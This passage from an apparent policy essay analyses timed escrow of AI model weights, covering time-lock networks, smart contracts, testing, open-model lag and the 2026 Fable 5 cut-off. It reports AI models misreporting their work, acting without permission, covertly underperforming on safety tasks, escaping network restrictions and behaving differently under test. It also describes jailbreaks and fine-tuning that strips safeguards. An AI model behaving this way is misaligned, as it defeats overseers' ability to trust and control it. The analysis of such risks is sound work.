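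On 1 March 2023 the League opened fastnet, a network that supported time-locked messages. Within a few months a user noticed that its signatures departed slightly from a technical standard. This would have made them awkward for other software to check, but it was not a security flaw. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, reports that the League considered running fastnet beside its replacement, which would have raised the load on the members' computers by 90 percent. The members instead voted to close it in December 2023 and delete their shares of its secret, after which nobody would be able to open a message locked to a later date.

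The League couldn't warn affected users individually because it doesn't know who uses its signatures. It postponed the closure, and drand eventually told users to move by 31 October 2024, 20 months after fastnet's launch. A depositor who had locked a model to fastnet for five years on launch day would have needed it to last until March 2028.

For a beneficiary, a closure like this is an unintended false stop. The beneficiary could have asked the depositor for a new lock, but it would have depended on the depositor's goodwill again, after having already held back for some time. Parties to an escrow could get the members to promise not to delete their shares, although a network's volunteers might be reluctant to bind themselves for five years to a deposit they know nothing about. The parties could also lock the key separately to two unrelated networks, so that either could open it. Both networks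 would then have to close to prevent the release, but a conspiracy in either one could release the model early.

The opposite failure also came close to happening. In February 2025 a League member who was writing his own version of the software found that the official version let one operator issue commands on behalf of the others. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) explains that a dishonest operator could have used this to remove the others step by step and lower the required number of signers until its own computers were enough, which would have given it the whole secret. The flaw dated from June 2024, so for eight months the requirement for a dozen signers offered little protection against a single insider. McClurg is confident that nobody used it against a major network, since the attack would have been obvious to everyone. Reviewers had read every line of the new code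 and auditors had examined the changes to its cryptography, but they missed the flaw.

An attack would be disastrous for an escrow even if everyone noticed it. The League could replace its secret and go on producing random numbers, but the beneficiaries could open the model the same day.

Advances in computing threaten both kinds of lock. A sufficiently large quantum computer could find the primes behind a puzzle, and drand warns that its cryptography would not resist one. This may not matter within five years, but the parties could not replace the locks on files they had already distributed.

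### Who has to hold the file

None of this helps if the custodian keeps the only encrypted copy. The key would appear on time in January 2032, but the custodian could still delete the file or refuse to hand it over. For the release to be irrevocable, each beneficiary has to have the encrypted weights from the start. This is easy to arrange, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary disk.

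Handing over the file in 2027 creates its own risks. A beneficiary can spend five years trying to steal the key from the depositor or bribe the people who run the network. When drand publishes its signature, anyone with a copy of the file can open it, including a thief who took the disk in 2028. The depositor can limit this second risk by encrypting each copy again with a key that only its beneficiary has, so that a thief would have to steal that key too.

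The beneficiary also needs to know that it has received a real model. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that a timed message might be junk, and that proving anything about its contents without revealing them is possible but difficult. A depositor could hand over terabytes of random numbers, benefit from five years of the others' restraint, and lose nothing until 2032. One of the sealed test machines described earlier for reviewers could help by testing the model, encrypting it and certifying that the encrypted file contains the model it tested. Both sides would then rely on the machine's maker.

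Computing capacity is different because the beneficiary already has the chips and needs only permission to use them fully. A ratchet could give that permission on schedule. But Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so the schedule would be unstoppable only if the chips rejected all such changes. They also describe how attackers bypass a chip's check on its own low-level software by disturbing the voltage during the check. If a chip isn't protected against this, its owner might lift the limit years early.

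### Public ledgers and secret keys

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. It runs as written and can move money without approval from a bank or court, which would suit an automatic release, but it can't keep a key secret. Every computer that checks the program must be able to read its data, so a key stored there would be public from the first day. If the key is stored in encrypted form, its secrecy depends on whoever can decrypt it.

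A contract can hold collateral, though, and pay it out on a set date without anyone's consent. Patell and Guest's version of escrow would fit this well if the assets can exist on a blockchain. But the contract would still depend on somebody to report whether a state had kept its word.

Even a payment on a blockchain can be undone if enough of the people who run the blockchain agree to change its software. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's own rules kept the attacker from moving the money for about four weeks. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum switched to software that sent the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. Some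 newer blockchains give a small security council the power to make such changes in an emergency.

In November 2017 a user, apparently by accident, destroyed shared code that several hundred wallets made by Parity depended on. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million. In 2018 Parity's supporters proposed a similar change to Ethereum that could have restored the wallets, but it didn't win enough support and the money stayed frozen. So a party to an automatic contract can't know in advance whether a rescue will come.

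The DAO's investors got their money back because ownership of ether is an entry in a record, which enough people can agree to rewrite. If the attacker had taken a secret key instead, no majority could have made him forget it. Likewise, in an escrow arrangement, a blockchain majority could reverse a payment of collateral but not the release of a model.

A program can also survive a government's attempt to stop it. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether comes from. Its developers had given up the power to change its main contracts in 2020. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that contracts nobody could alter or control were not property, so the law the Treasury had used did not allow it to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The contracts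 kept working throughout for anyone who connected to them. The developers could still be prosecuted, and a Dutch court convicted one of them of money laundering in May 2024. An official who signed away a state's power to stop a release might also face prosecution if the model later did harm.

### Locks that someone can cancel

Parties who want a timed release that can still be cancelled can combine a time lock with a group of key-holders. The depositor splits K into two halves and locks one until January 2032. Five reviewers share the other half so that any three can recover it. Even if all five conspire, they can't release the model early, because they lack the timed half. But any three can cancel the release by destroying their shares. This power is a full override, and beneficiaries would find it no easier to accept than any other override.

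Splitting the key differently produces a hold that expires by itself. The depositor makes two locked copies of K. The first can be opened from 1 January 2032 if three of the reviewers cooperate, and the second can be opened from the end of June without anyone's help. The beneficiaries therefore get the model in January if the reviewers are satisfied, and in June if the reviewers object or do nothing. The reviewers cannot extend the hold, so no one has to be trusted to end it.

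The June copy opens regardless of what the reviewers have found. At L = 2,000, the level of harm used earlier for a very dangerous model, an unstoppable release with no hold was worth −110 on average. A hold of this kind would be worth about −112, unless people used the six months to protect themselves. The terms suggested earlier avoided this by letting the reviewers refuse permanently in their last vote. To allow that, the depositor would have to leave out the June copy, and then the reviewers could also keep a safe model locked forever by not acting. Encryption can require that a date has passed or that a number of people agree, but it cannot allow a refusal only when the danger is real.

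A calendar date is the only release condition that the parties can put beyond everyone's control, because someone has to certify that any other condition has been met. The most reliable lock therefore uses one of the conditions that Finke rates least accurate.

| What the parties set up | Who could open it early | Who could stop it | What nobody could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian holds the file and the key | The custodian, or whoever seizes the deposit | The same people | A leaked model |
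| Beneficiary holds the file and a puzzle | Anyone with the file and the primes, or a much faster machine | Only the beneficiary | A dangerous model, or a puzzle of the wrong length |
| Beneficiary holds the file, and a network will publish the key | k members, or an insider who finds a flaw | n − k + 1 members | A dangerous model, or deleted shares |
| The same, with reviewers holding half of the key | Nobody, unless the time lock and the reviewers both fail | Also enough reviewers to withhold their half | Destroyed shares, or a dangerous model that the reviewers let through |
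| Collateral in a smart contract | Anyone who finds a mistake in the program | Most of the people who run the blockchain | Money frozen by a mistake, unless they agree to a rescue |

If a depositor discovered in 2029 that its puzzle-locked model could help design a pathogen, it could try to stop the release only by persuasion or force. It could offer the beneficiaries a safer model, or chips, in exchange for destroying their encrypted files. They might well accept, since a pathogen could infect them too, but the depositor could not be sure that they had kept no copy.

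## Would a danger be found in time, and would stopping still help?

The depositor in that example at least learned of the danger three years before the handover. In the earlier calculations, dangers were usually found in time, with illustrative values of 0.1 for p, the chance of danger, and 0.8 for d, the share of dangers caught. Evidence for either number has to come from models that companies have tested, launched and occasionally held back. Even when a danger is found in time, a stop may not be justified if the people it is meant to keep from the model can get an equivalent one elsewhere.

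### Faults found before launch and after it

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its leading model, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September because of internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at finishing complex tasks, as Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior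 Release* (2026).

So a developer's tests can catch a fault that appears only in the finished model, and a company will sometimes postpone a launch because of one. But OpenAI had advantages that an escrow's reviewers would lack. It could run the model freely, compare it with the previous version, and expect to sell a repaired one within weeks. The fault was also in the model's obedience. A government that received the weights could train such a fault away or make it worse, whereas an ability to design pathogens would be available to anyone with the weights who wanted to use it.

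Other faults have surfaced only after launch. About two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. At the end of October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model whose weights anyone can download, had turned security repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, as summarised in its *Open-weight models*. Such attacks are possible because software makers often publish the code of a repair before users receive the update. By the time of the report, nobody could withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that people might recognise a dangerous threshold only after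 somebody had released and misused a model that crossed it.

There can also be a delay between finding a fault and acting on it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was still in training got round the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That is quick for most organisations, but an escrow that released its key automatically could complete the release in seconds.

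Tests are becoming harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". More models can now tell a test from real use, and some change their behaviour when they do, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to test results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Testing a locked deposit on sealed machines, as suggested earlier, would probably make the problem worse, because a model that receives only test questions can easily tell that it is being tested.

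One advantage of a five-year escrow over a product launch is that ordinary users may keep using the depositor's own copy in the meantime. A fault like the one in GPT-6 Astra would then come to light long before 2032, so d should rise with time for a deposit that does not change. But this depends on the depositor reporting what it finds, and ordinary use does little to reveal dangers that appear only after someone strips out the safeguards and retrains the model, which ordinary users cannot do.

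### How soon others have an equal model

Open models are the easiest substitute to measure. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The gap between the best open and closed models on the same day averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

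The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to attack computer systems. Its tests, from the summer of 2026, were a set of 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI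 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI does not claim that the lag will stay this short. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023, and it says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will make similar gains. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model.

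Whoever stops an escrowed release would have no say over open-weight models released by others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that even the White House's voluntary review of leading models for cyber risk does not seem to cover open ones so far.

### What a stop delays, and for whom

Commey's model, the source of the earlier rate at which adversaries find substitutes, has a separate rate for ordinary defenders. In the baseline, defenders take about 17 months on average to find a substitute, while adversaries take just over a year. Whenever adversaries are faster, withholding a capability creates a period in which they have it and defenders don't. The model also counts misuse by opportunists, the benefits of wide access and a one-off penalty for releasing something that nobody can recall. It assumes that sophisticated users can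 remove any safeguard.

With the baseline numbers, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate publication with safeguards was a close second, hosted access was clearly worse, and publication with few restrictions was worst. Across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent and early access for defenders in 31.3 percent. Hosted access, the only one of the four policies that keeps a lasting power to stop, was best in 2.5 percent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. Its overall share fell to 7.7 percent when Commey narrowed the ranges of all the inputs and rose to 32.3 percent when he widened them.

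The model is therefore a better guide to which inputs matter than to which policy is right. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time adversaries need to find a substitute. He warns that this time is not the same as the lag between open and closed models. A group might need longer than the lag because the largest open models require a lot of hardware, or less time because it steals what it wants. The model also treats each group's search as independent, so it leaves out the possibility that a single open release gives everyone an equal model on the same day, which is the event most likely to make an escrow pointless.

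The earlier finding that an override would not be worth keeping against such adversaries was based on a fixed benefit of 100 to the beneficiaries. But the beneficiaries can also find substitutes, and if they did so at the same rate as the defenders, the benefit of the release would fall to about 3. The override would then be worth keeping, because it would prevent expected harm of 1.4 and wrongly withhold a benefit of 0.3. These amounts are so small that no state would have held back from training for five years to obtain the model, so substitutes would make the escrow worthless well before they determined whether it should have an override.

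Commey's model also gives a rough answer to whether a temporary hold buys useful preparation. If defenders get access at the start of the hold, the chance that they deploy a protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the hold ends is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the length of the hold in years. In the baseline μ is 2.5, so a deployment takes about five months on average, and λ is 0.95. A hold of 90 days would then succeed about 42 percent of the time and one of 180 days about 59 percent. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), even a full year succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Slow defenders may be the more realistic case for public services. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web quotes, points out that a ransomware gang can change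 its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

### A frozen model, a renewed model and computing capacity

If other developers kept training, a model locked up in 2027 would be nearly worthless by 2032, and stopping its release would achieve almost nothing. The running example avoids this by assuming a general halt on training. But the lags described above come from a period when anyone could train, and a halt would freeze them, so the open models of 2027 would stay a few months of progress behind the deposit. The beneficiaries would gain only that difference in 2032, so a stop could withhold no more than that. It would be about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, unless the depositor had locked up a model well beyond any it had released. That is plausible for a state with a long lead, and outsiders would know least about the model in that case.

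A frozen deposit would become safer in one way over time, since defenders could spend five years preparing for a known model. But by then, many more groups could afford to run a leaked copy. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found hardware costs falling by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the machines needed to run the model would cost about 17 percent as much in 2032 as in 2027.

The parties would have to choose between a model they understood well and one that others did not already have. If the depositor replaced the deposit every year, it would keep more of its value, but people would have used the released model for months instead of years. OpenAI took about two months to report the fault in GPT-6 Astra, and dangers that depend on new tools or unusual users could take much longer to find. If training continued elsewhere, open models would catch up in roughly four to seven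 months, so a hold of 180 days could use up most of the lead.

Chips become more useful as open models improve, because the best open models need a lot of them, so a promise of computing capacity still serves its purpose. But the promise has to keep up with the market, since a quantity fixed in 2027 would lose most of its value by 2032 if costs fell at the rate above. The danger is also harder to assess in advance. Nobody can test chips for it in 2027, because it depends on which models exist in 2032 and what their owners do with them.

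| Deposit | Value in 2032 if others keep training | What people know about its dangers | What a stop achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen in 2027 | Almost none | A great deal, if the depositor reports honestly | Almost nothing |
| Model replaced every year | A lead of a few months | Only what months of use have revealed | A few months to prepare |
| Computing capacity | Lasting, if the promise keeps up with newer chips | Little, since it depends on future models | A limit on the scale of use, while the chips still obey it |

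### Limiting harm after the handover

Missing a danger before release would matter less if someone could limit the damage afterwards, but for weights, current results are poor. Gomes reports that AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes. He also cites Qi and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safeguards with ten examples for less than 20 cents, using the company's own retraining service. In 2026, AISI reported that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI recommends combining several protections and says that none guarantees safety.

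Hosting a model doesn't make its safeguards reliable either. Attackers who hide instructions in the material a model reads succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. But a host can repair a safeguard after it fails.

Removable safeguards may still stop careless or unskilled users. Commey assumes in his baseline that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but he did not measure this. In an escrow, they would not stop a government that wanted to misuse the model, but they might help a little if a copy leaked to people without the skill to retrain it.

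Chips already delivered offer more scope for intervention if they contain controls, such as the limits on unverified work that Gomes proposes. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location checks through a firmware update a manageable technical problem, but enforcing export controls a hard one. Evidence of smuggling supports them. According to Gomes, the US Department of Justice broke up a network in December 2025 that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. No one can slow down chips that escape the controls altogether.

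A limit on computing also works better against harms that need a lot of computing than against those that need little. AISI estimated that one simulated network attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $1,000 could run the cheapest attack more than 800 times. Slowing the chips a hundredfold would greatly reduce mass fraud or a large automated research programme, but an attacker could still make a handful of serious attempts. The limit would also weaken with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less.

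Controls after release could matter a lot even if they only partly worked. If they prevented half the harm from a dangerous model, L would fall from 2,000 to 1,000. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.1, the override would then need to catch only 19 percent of dangers, instead of 60 percent, for the escrow to beat keeping the model locked for good. No test of safeguards or chip controls yet supports the assumption that they would prevent half the harm when a state holds the weights.

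### Which values of p and d the evidence allows

The value of p depends on what counts as dangerous. If a model counts as dangerous when its developer rates its abilities as dangerous, p is close to 1 for the best models of 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. It released both behind safeguards and monitoring that would not apply to a copy of the weights. Parties who put such a model in escrow would know about these abilities when they signed, so they would need to decide then whether the beneficiaries could be trusted with them. An override meant for new discoveries would not help.

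If p means the chance of a serious danger that nobody suspected at signing, it cannot be estimated. All three Astra models had a fault that was discovered after training. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and adjusted it before launch. If danger is defined broadly, 0.1 is therefore too low for a new model. But none of these faults is known to have caused a catastrophe, and three models from one company are too few to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If equally capable models are freely available, the chance that releasing a frozen deposit would add a serious new danger is close to zero.

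The evidence shows only that d is above 0 and below 1. OpenAI's tests caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but its monitors missed the fault in GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers would probably be best at finding abilities for which they have standard tasks, such as breaking into networks. They would be worse at finding misbehaviour that a model shows only when it does not recognise a test. There is no basis for estimating d for dangers that emerge after years of retraining with better tools.

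It is possible to say how high d would have to be. With B = 100, f = 0.1 and no value placed on the restraint that the promise secures, an escrow with an override beats keeping the model locked only if reviewers catch at least these shares of dangerous models:

| Chance of danger p | Harm L = 500 | Harm L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Any share | Any share |
| 0.1 | Any share | 60 percent |
| 0.3 | 58 percent | 90 percent |
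| 0.5 | 82 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.9 | 98 percent | 99.5 percent |

When L = 2,000 and p is below about 0.04, the escrow is worth having even if evaluators catch no dangers. At higher values of p, whether it is worth having depends on their catch rate, which none of these evaluators has measured because they would need a list of the dangers they missed.

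## How powers to stop have been used

Most of the calculations so far set f, the rate of false stops, at 0.1, but that figure is an assumption, and the beneficiaries that give up the most by joining could tolerate a rate only slightly higher. No AI escrow is in operation, so the nearest evidence is how governments and small groups have acted when they held comparable powers over hosted AI models, sanctions relief, nuclear fuel and blockchains.

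### The cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploited them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Customers had only hosted access to both models, so access could still be stopped after the release.

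Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

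Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without describing the threat. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

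Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or to release it to any foreign person. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

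#### Whether the danger was real

Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion.

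When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic adds that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. All of these claims come from Anthropic, which the order hurt. But the test with other models is easy to repeat, and it helps answer the right question, which is how much the release added to what attackers already had.

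The government may have had wider concerns. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defences.

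If those were the real reasons, the jailbreak was mostly an occasion to act on them. A hold to give defenders time is easier to justify than a hold over a minor jailbreak. But it would still have required an explanation of why the stop covered allied governments and why a narrower one would not have been enough. A few weeks earlier, at the government's request, Anthropic had quickly cut off a single telecommunications company without affecting anyone else.

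#### Who checked

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through such a review and did not need one. He said the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, and when asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

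The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner without naming such a use. The essay also questions whether answering a user's question is an export, because the user never sees the weights or the code. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

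Objections came quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. None of these objections could end the stop by itself, and the order had no expiry date that would have forced the department to defend it.

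#### How it ended

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

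In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on rules for future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company fell short. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often, so the stop still inconveniences users slightly.

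Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to use against them if they did not follow the voluntary review process. A power of this kind can therefore hold back releases even when no one invokes it, and a count of stops does not include those delays.

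#### The reaction abroad

Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House rather than the company. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

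Many politicians called the order a kill switch. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5 without warning. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. According to RUSI, a group of British firms announced plans for a national frontier model. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, asked for more digital independence in *Dependence Day?* (2026). Christakis (2026) disagreed with the kill-switch reading in *The Anthropic episode* and argued that the measure was not aimed at Europe or any other ally.

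At the earlier rate of 15 percent a year, the 18-day cut-off reduced the value to a beneficiary by less than 1 of the original 100. It also changed other governments' view of how readily Washington would stop access, which matters far more to anyone considering an escrow. If a beneficiary that had expected f to be 0.1 now expects 0.3, the value it places on the next promise falls from 81 to 63, a loss more than twenty times that from the delay. An override that seems to do little harm each time it is used can therefore make the depositor's later agreements much less valuable to beneficiaries.

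#### What has stayed secret

Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June four days after Anthropic received it. The letters of 26 and 30 June reached the public only through reporters who had seen them. The government has not published its assessment of the jailbreak, the list of approved organisations, or any test that Anthropic had to pass. Gold wrote in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the risks the company had addressed were undisclosed. RUSI has a broader complaint about access to American models. It says the threshold for government review is classified and outsiders cannot see the criteria.

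Based on the published evidence, this was a false stop when judged by the reason officials gave. Without the assessment, nobody can say whether it was also false when judged by the wider reasons.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution lifted the UN sanctions but included a way to bring them back, usually called snapback.

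Any one of the participating states could start the process by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief, and if that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed new sanctions, but here a veto could only defeat the resolution, which might speed the return of the sanctions but could not prevent it.

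The resolution and its snapback clause were due to lapse on 18 October 2025. On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The deal had allowed 3.67 percent. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for that uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay* reports that the French ambassador told the Council the three countries' foreign ministers had met their Iranian counterpart twice during the 30 days.

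The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September. Before the vote, Russia's representative argued that snapback had no legal, political or procedural grounds and called the three European states "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China argued that the Europeans had failed to deliver the economic benefits of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They then proposed a six-month extension of the deal. On 26 September nine members voted against it, four voted for it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next evening.

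Nobody checked the complaint before it took effect. The resolution told the Council to take account of the states' views and of any opinion from an advisory board, but members could vote for any reason. The only real safeguard against misuse was that the complaint had to come from a participant in the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 but still tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected its standing, the Council's president declined to act, and the American announcement that sanctions had returned had almost no effect at the UN.

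The 2025 stop is hard to classify as true or false. Iran had clearly exceeded the limits, but it started doing so a year after the United States had withdrawn and reimposed its own sanctions. Europeans who cared about the uranium and Russians who cared about the order of the breaches could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the stop was justified. The same difficulty would arise under an escrow agreement if the beneficiaries broke a rule after the depositor had broken another.

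Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three countries, and in November it declared an end to its September understanding on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions and said in October that Resolution 2231 had simply expired. States have acted on opposite views of whether the stop happened. Each government can follow its own view on sanctions, but a custodian with a single model has to choose one, and a custodian made up of several states might be divided in the same way.

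Because the process took 30 days, the Europeans would have lost the power for good if they had waited past the middle of September. The approaching deadline gave them a reason to act that was unrelated to what Iran had done that summer. A depositor whose right to object ends on the release date would be under the same pressure.

### Guaranteed supplies of nuclear fuel

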